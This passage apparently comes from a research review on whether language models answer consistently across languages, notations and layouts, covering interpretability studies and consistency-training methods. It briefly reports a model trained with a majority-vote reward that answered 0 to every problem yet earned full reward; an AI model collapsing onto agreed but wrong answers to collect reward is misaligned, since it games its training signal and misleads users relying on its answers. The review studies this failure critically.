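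The printed figures also need correcting. All five confidence intervals lie entirely below their estimates, although an interval calculated in this way should normally contain the average. This is possibly because the estimates come from each model's best layer and the intervals from several layers. In another table, Mistral's overlap is 0.557 when the whole hidden state is patched from prose to mathematics at the best layer, but in the main results it is 0.726 for the same change averaged over all layers. An average can't exceed the best value, so at least one label or figure must be wrong.

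### Is code further from English than Chinese is?

The most interesting claim in the TriForm paper concerns code. These are the overlaps in next tokens when Yuan and Su patched the whole hidden state of the last token, averaged over layers:

| Model | English to mathematics | English to Chinese | English to Python | Python to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
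| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

They explain the gap between mathematics and Python by distinguishing *declarative* forms, which state what is true, from *procedural* forms, which give steps to carry out. On this view, prose and formulas are close because both are declarative, while a program is procedural.

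The results for Chinese are a problem for this argument. In every model, English is closer to mathematics than to Chinese, which conflicts with the initial assumption that changing language is a fairly mild test. The distinction between declarative and other text can't explain this either, because Chinese prose is as declarative as English prose.

The measure may mostly reflect which tokens tend to follow each kind of text. An English sentence and a formula can both be followed by a line break or an English word, while a Chinese sentence is more likely to be followed by Chinese characters, and a Python function by indentation or another definition. If researchers replace the whole hidden state at the last layer, the model predicts whatever would have followed the source text. The obvious baseline is therefore the overlap between the tokens that follow the two texts without patching, which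 the paper does not report.

Wu and colleagues failed to match functions with their descriptions, which is some independent evidence that code differs from prose. But a function that is defined and never run does not have the same content as the English inference. Measured by CKA, notation is also almost as well aligned as language in all five models, and slightly better in GPT-2 XL.

A better test of the declarative–procedural explanation would vary whether a text is code or English separately from whether it states a fact or gives a procedure. For example, `assert gcd(48, 18) == 6` states a fact in Python, while "Divide 48 by 18, keep the remainder, and repeat" gives a procedure in English. If Yuan and Su are right, the model should represent an English statement of the fact more like the Python assertion than like the English procedure.

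### Features that look alike but cannot be swapped

A hidden state is hard to interpret because each of its numbers contributes to many things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the state as a short list of active *features* from a dictionary of thousands. One feature might respond to sport and another to the end of a sentence.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to test whether similar representations have the same function. They gave five models with up to 4 billion parameters MGSM problems in six languages and, for each model, kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. At each layer, they replaced the values of features active in two languages, substituting those from one language for those in the other, and measured how much the next-token probabilities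 changed. The change should be small if a feature has the same function in both languages.

For each layer, one autoencoder was trained in the ordinary way, and a second was also trained to give similar features to solutions of the same problem. The language models themselves did not change.

| Model | Features shared between languages (ordinary version) | Average rise in CKA with the extra goal | Layers where swapping became less disruptive |
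|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

CKA rose at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive at only 39 of 78 layers. Llama had the largest rise in CKA, but swaps became less disruptive at fewer than half of its layers and at none of Gemma's. Looking only at CKA would have led to the wrong conclusion about both models.

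The Gemma results also show that sharing many features does not make them interchangeable. At layer 15, 96.5% of the ordinary autoencoder's active features were shared, yet swapping their values changed the most likely next token 63% of the time. In Llama, where hardly any features were shared, swaps changed it only 9% to 18% of the time. But a swap in Llama replaces about five to eight features, while one in Gemma replaces more than 110, so the lower rate does not show that Llama's features are more interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang rightly divide the disruption by the number of features when they compare the two autoencoders.

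The experiment probably overstates how much of the disruption comes from language. Each model wrote only one solution per problem and language, so the same-language comparison apparently replaced a solution's values with identical ones. Swapping in values from a second English solution, with different wording and steps, might also have disrupted the first. The swaps matched tokens by their distance from the end of the reasoning, so they may have paired tokens from different steps. The study also did not check whether swapping changed the final number, and a changed next token need not change it.

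### Feature labels in two alphabets

Researchers usually have another language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether features still respond to the content their labels describe when that content is written in a different form. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one to the other without loss.

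Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian alphabets, and native speakers checked the rewordings. The score is the number of features that two versions share divided by the number active in either. Averaged over the layers of Gemma 3 27B, the results were:

| What changed | Overlap in features |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Serbian Cyrillic to Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording (within English) | 0.63 |
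| Language (Serbian to Russian) | 0.50 |
| All three (English to reworded Russian) | 0.39 |
| Unrelated sentences (English and Russian) | 0.13 |

Rewording an English sentence changed more features than switching the alphabet of a Serbian one. The combined change had a smaller effect than the separate ones suggest, since multiplying the first three scores gives 0.23. This comparison is rough because the rows use different pairs of languages. None of the changes involved notation or layout.

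Karne then selected features that responded to both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose labels described content. At layer 53, these features failed to respond to 7% of English rewordings, 26% of sentences in Serbian Latin and 35% in Serbian Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

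Karne acknowledges that choosing features that work in English and Russian makes those two languages look better. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is fairer, and the gap there is hard to attribute to a difference in meaning. A more general feature may have replaced a specific one that failed, so the model could still have represented the sentence's meaning. But anyone who uses a feature to monitor a model for dangerous content should test it in every language and script that people will use.

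### The same number in different directions

A model can also get the same answer from representations that are not aligned. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B addition and subtraction problems as text and as pictures of the text. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they found 22 directions that control the answer. When the model was working on 17 + 14 and they replaced its values along these directions with those from a problem whose answer is 52, it usually wrote 52 instead of 31.

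On problems with the same operation, directions found for text recovered only 53.2% of the effect on average when applied to pictures. After the researchers rotated and rescaled the values to fit, recovery rose to 91.4%, while a random rotation did not work. The model therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same pattern for text and pictures but orients the pattern differently. RSA and CKA cannot detect the difference in orientation, because rotation leaves both scores unchanged.

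Juan and colleagues also checked whether the shared pattern only reflected the digit the model was about to write, a doubt that also applies to TriForm's patching results. They separated out the nine directions that determine the current digit and tested the other 13. For two numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, swapping these 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to match the inserted number 77.6% of the time. The shared pattern therefore represented the whole number, not just the next token.

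A picture changes the medium rather than the language, notation or format, but there is similar evidence for notation. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared "3" with "three" in sentences about the numbers 1 to 9. In BERT, an early language model, digits and number words occupied separate regions, but the numbers seemed to follow the same order in both. This finding rests mainly on a two-dimensional plot of a space with hundreds of dimensions, and such plots can distort distances. Most of the study's calculations used only digits and compared tasks, such as counting and finding the next number. The directions for different tasks overlapped little, but simple linear formulas could largely convert one task's directions into another's.

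### Shared machinery, different answers

The opposite case, in which a model shares most of its processing between two forms but still answers one of them wrongly, matters more to users. When Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" ranked first in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto). In many of the errors they examined, the right answer was prominent until the last few layers, where a wrong answer in the target language overtook it. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a similar failure in Spanish, in which the model retrieved "London" but did not produce *Londres*.

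Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the final layers with a simple linear formula fitted to correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. This is evidence that the last layers cause some of the errors, but the replacement reduced errors by only about a sixth. Some of the others probably begin earlier. According to *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a model can fail by forming the right answer in English and converting it badly, or by never forming the right answer.

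The strength of a shared process can also matter. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The output of some heads seems to identify the task. It corresponds to words like "cities" when the model has to give a country's capital, and to "opposite" when it has to give an antonym. The paper compares prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

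On average, 73% of these task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt, yet Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on antonyms differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. The heads were more active when the model answered correctly, and strengthening their output corrected some of its wrong answers. The definition of a task head was lenient, since only one of the head's top ten words had to match the task in at least 10% of prompts. The strengthening experiment is better evidence than the 73% overlap because it changed the model's answers.

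The two kinds of prompt are not quite an equivalence set, because a model has to infer the task from the examples, so a wrong answer could come from an ambiguous prompt. Even so, the finding could plausibly explain inconsistency in general, since a rare notation or an odd layout might activate the right process too weakly to overcome a competing one.

### What internal likeness implies about answers

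If the last tokens of two texts had the same hidden state at the final layer, the model would assign the same next-token probabilities after both texts. A high similarity score does not guarantee this, because a small difference between the states can change which of two nearly tied tokens is more likely. For translations, identical final states would be a fault, because the answers should be in different languages.

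A model can give consistent answers across formats without having similar internal states. Gemma 4 used different internal directions for the text and picture versions of sums that it got right in both formats. Developers therefore cannot rely on a similarity score for internal states instead of testing the answers.

Internal measurements are more useful for explaining an inconsistency that testing has already found. Suppose a hospital's model names the right drug in English and the wrong one in Danish. If the right drug ranks high in the middle layers for the Danish question, the model is probably failing at the output step, and also asking for the drug's English name might help. If the right drug never appears there, the model may not be retrieving the fact at all. Adding the English name of the condition to the question might then work better, as it did for the names Liu and colleagues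 tested. The hospital can check this only with access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide.

The internal evidence does not show whether language, notation or layout is the hardest change. TriForm's CKA scores put the three close together, while its patching results put Python furthest from English and mathematics nearer than Chinese. TriForm also has no combined forms, such as Chinese sentences set out in labelled steps. Researchers could improve on it by asking the items as questions, adding some combined forms, and recording both answers and hidden states. They could then check whether a model gives the same answer more often on items with more similar states, after allowing for item difficulty.

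## Evidence from training models to be consistent

Researchers can use training as an experiment by changing one thing about a model and testing it again. If training a model to be consistent across languages also made it consistent across layouts, the two kinds of inconsistency would probably have a common cause. The studies in this section use *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples.

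### A reward for being right in every language

Ordinary training marks each answer separately, while a consistency objective marks a set of answers together. In a general form given by Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, training maximises

ordinary score + λ × consistency score

The consistency score could be 0 when the answers in a set agree and −1 when they don't, and λ sets how much weight agreement gets. The ordinary score, which depends on correct answers or other outside feedback, prevents trivial solutions such as giving the same reply to everything.

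*PolyFact* has 58,807 multiple-choice questions about facts, each in 12 languages. One of its training methods pools a model's answers across languages. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and an attempt consists of one answer per language. It earns 1 point for each right answer, nothing for a wrong option and −0.5 for a reply that matches no option, plus a bonus of 1 if every language is right. Here is an invented example with three languages and three attempts, where the right answer is London:

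| Attempt | English | Spanish | Swahili | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London | Londres | London | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 2 | London | Londres | Paris | 2 |
| 3 | Paris | París | Paris | 0 |

The average reward is 2. Training makes the answers in attempt 1 more likely and those in attempt 3 less likely. Attempt 2 has no effect because its reward is average. Attempt 3 is perfectly consistent but gets no reward, because the bonus is only for agreement on the right answer.

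### Four methods compared

The study compared this pooled reward with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer in each language separately. Direct consistency optimisation (DCO) brings the model's probabilities for the same answer in different languages closer together. CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for the other languages. The table gives each model's scores before training and the change in percentage points after training. The first column covers the nine better-resourced languages, and the last covers a separate test without answer options.

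| Model and method | Accuracy | Right in all 12 languages | Accuracy in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B before training** | 46.7% | 1.7% | 24.6% |
| Supervised | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 |
| Pooled reward | +2.7 | +0.2 | +8.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B before training** | 54.2% | 5.3% | 47.7% |
| Supervised | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
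| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 |
| Pooled reward | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 |

No method was best at everything. Supervised training raised accuracy the most on the kind of question used in training, and DCO raised consistency the most. The paper suggests that DCO mainly moves probability between the listed options, which helps little when no options are listed. CM-Align did best in free text on OLMo, which was trained mostly on English, and the pooled reward did best on the more multilingual Qwen. These explanations are plausible but are based on two models.

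The pooled reward hardly changed how often OLMo was right in all 12 languages, although it includes a bonus for exactly that. OLMo started at 1.7%, so it may have received the bonus too rarely to learn from it.

DCO also made some mistakes more consistent. The share of facts that the model got consistently wrong across all 12 languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1% for OLMo and from 1.7% to 3.0% for Qwen.

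### How agreement can spread a mistake

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced DCO, which needs no right answers. In its simplest version, training aims for

new probability in English ∝ old probability in English × old probability in Swahili

and the same for Swahili. Suppose the model gives Rome 80% and Milan 20% in English, and Rome 40% and Milan 60% in Swahili. The products are 0.32 and 0.12, so both languages end up with 73% for Rome, the right answer. But if the model had started with 90% for Milan in Swahili, both would end up with 69% for Milan. The more confident language wins.

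This often improves accuracy because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong. Qwen2.5 14B's probabilities were much more spread out on general-knowledge questions it got wrong than on those it got right. The method can also give one language more influence than the other, and an experiment with English and Swahili tested the effect of giving the weaker language more influence. Consistency, measured by RankC, started at 49.4.

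| Language with more influence | Consistency after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English | 56.6 | Almost none | +4.2 |

Of the three settings, the one with the highest consistency also lost by far the most accuracy, so a developer who looked only at consistency would have chosen the worst one.

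### Mixing languages within a sentence

Another approach changes the training text instead of the reward. *Code-switched* text puts words from one language into sentences in another, and *word alignment* training teaches a model to match words with their translations. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, compared existing models that had received such training with a similar model that had not. They took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of …", replaced the name with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages, and checked whether each model's predictions changed.

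Both kinds of training made predictions noticeably more consistent, especially for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Training models to follow instructions hardly helped, and the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B was no more consistent than the base version. The paper shows these results mainly in graphs.

Code-switched training closely resembles the test, since both put foreign names into sentences, so the gain from it may partly reflect practice at the task. The gain from word alignment is better evidence of a general improvement. Neither result shows that the answers became more accurate, because the measure does not depend on whether they are correct.

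### One question in four answer formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each format had three wordings, and a model had to get at least two of them right to pass in that format. These are the results for GLM4 9B:

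| Fine-tuning | Right in at least one format | Right in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| A random 30% of questions in all four formats | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The models in the second and third rows received the same amount of training, so the gain must come from the variety of formats. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.7% to 13.4% when trained on all questions in all formats, but was almost unchanged at 6.8% when trained on multiple choice alone.

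Accuracy rose along with consistency, as one would expect from training on correct answers. GLM4's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 24.8% to 32.5%, so some of the rise in the full-consistency rate comes from higher accuracy. The formats also differ in difficulty, since a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question. All four formats appeared in training, so the main test does not show whether training would also help with a fifth.

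### Letting the model vote

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own majority answers instead of correct answers, which are expensive to collect. The model classifies each text under 4 to 15 prompt templates. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, training treats that answer as correct. It also moves the model's low-confidence and minority predictions towards its confident majority predictions. Training skips any text without a majority answer.

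On 11 English datasets, the average pairwise agreement of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Its average F₁, a score from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. The averages hide large differences:

| Task | Agreement before | Agreement after | F₁ before | F₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the end of a story (StoryCloze) | 85.2% | 97.3% | 85.4 | 96.3 |
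| Whether one text follows from another (ANLI, round 3) | 52.8% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 35.8 |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 85.0% | 87.0% | 11.5 | 10.0 |

When the model was already mostly right, the vote corrected its occasional mistakes. On ANLI, agreement rose by 16 points, but the final score was hardly better than guessing among the three labels. On WiC, the high agreement and very low F₁ suggest that the model gave nearly every pair the same label, which a vote can't correct.

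### Why agreement alone permits wrong answers

Suppose a model gives Marrakesh as Morocco's capital 60% of the time and Rabat 40% of the time, independently under each of 15 templates. Marrakesh wins the majority vote about 79% of the time. If training then raises its probability under each template to 70%, it wins about 95% of the time. Training keeps reinforcing the mistake, and nothing in the reward corrects it.

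*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a reward of this kind, based on votes among repeated answers to a single prompt, drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After long training on science problems with a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5 3B answered 0 to every problem. In one example, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar but still gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

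Voting did not end this way in most of the Flip-Flop results. Researchers have not settled when training without right answers works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). A developer can reduce the risk by checking a sample of the majority answers before training on them.

### Fine-tuning on programs

Training on correct solutions does not remove inconsistency either. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on school maths problems with correct Python solutions, then tested the models on 1,121 problems and 6,701 variants with different numbers. As in Multilingual GSM-Symbolic, a problem and its variants are not an equivalence set, so consistency here means solving all of them or failing all of them.

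| Result | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Mistral 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original problems | 83.6% | 88.2% | 58.2% | 61% |
| Accuracy on the variants | 69.2% | 74.6% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Problems right in the original but wrong in some variant | 431 | 212 | 416 | 272 |
| Problems wrong in the original and every variant | 20 | 48 | 158 | 204 |

After training, the number of problems that Llama solved in the original but failed in some variant had fallen by half. But the gap in accuracy between originals and variants barely changed, from 14.4 points to 13.7. The number of problems that Llama failed in every version more than doubled. Among the problems whose original it got wrong, the share where it also failed every variant rose from about one in nine to more than one in three.

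Zhou and colleagues read 20 of these consistent failures. Some had the same error in every version, and others had a small set of recurring errors. Nothing in the training rewarded agreement, so these failures have a different cause from those produced by a bad vote. The models may have learned a fixed procedure for each type of problem. For example, a program that calculates how many four-seat cars 25 pupils need but doesn't round up will also be wrong for 26 and 27 pupils.

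The paper summarises its finding as "consistency without correctness", which is too strong, because Llama's accuracy rose by about 5 points on both originals and variants. The paper also allows for rounding when it counts errors but not when it measures the 14-point gap. With rounding allowed, Llama's gap would be about 8 points before training and 5 after, so it probably did narrow somewhat. About 8% of the variants also have wrong answer keys, though the paper reports that removing them makes only a modest difference. The increase in stable errors is harder to dismiss because it appears in both models.

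The improvement barely carried over to other ways of answering or to harder problems. When Llama reasoned in prose instead of writing a program, the number of problems it solved in their original form but got wrong in at least one variant fell only from 611 to about 585. On MATH, a set of harder problems, its accuracy fell slightly and its consistency hardly changed.

### Does training on one axis help on another?

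Several studies tested a model on something that its training had left out.

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in 12 languages, pooled reward (OLMo) | Ten other languages | Accuracy rose 5.9 points, compared with 8.4 in trained languages |
| Multiple-choice facts, four methods | Free-text answers | Accuracy changed by −0.6 to +11.8 points |
| Microeconomics questions, DCO | Other school and college subjects | Consistency between languages rose about 11 points |
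| Prompt templates for one English task, Flip-Flop | Other English tasks | Agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs of tasks |
| Maths solutions as programs | Reasoning in prose | Almost no change |

The first, third and fourth rows show that the effects of consistency training can carry over to new languages, subjects and tasks when the kind of change is the same in training and testing. The second row tests transfer from one answer format to another, but it measures accuracy rather than consistency. Only the last row tests transfer across the symbolic axis, and there the gain disappeared.

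Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared training methods on four models and found that, even within English, an objective rewarding similar outputs made the models consistent only on data like the training data. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings of a prompt pushed in opposite directions during training. Methods that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models. It would be useful to know whether a translation and a JSON record conflict more than two English wordings do.

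None of these studies trained a model to be consistent across languages and then tested its consistency across notations or layouts, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues, who developed DCO, suggest applying it to paraphrases but did not try this. Hejabi and colleagues list other languages and code among the things they did not test.

The missing experiment would train four copies of one model. Three would train on the same questions, one with translations, one with changes of notation and one with changes of layout. The fourth would get an equal amount of training on the canonical forms alone, like the multiple-choice control for GLM4. Testing every copy on all three axes would show whether consistency learned on one axis carries over to the others, and counting shared wrong answers would show whether mistakes carry over with it.
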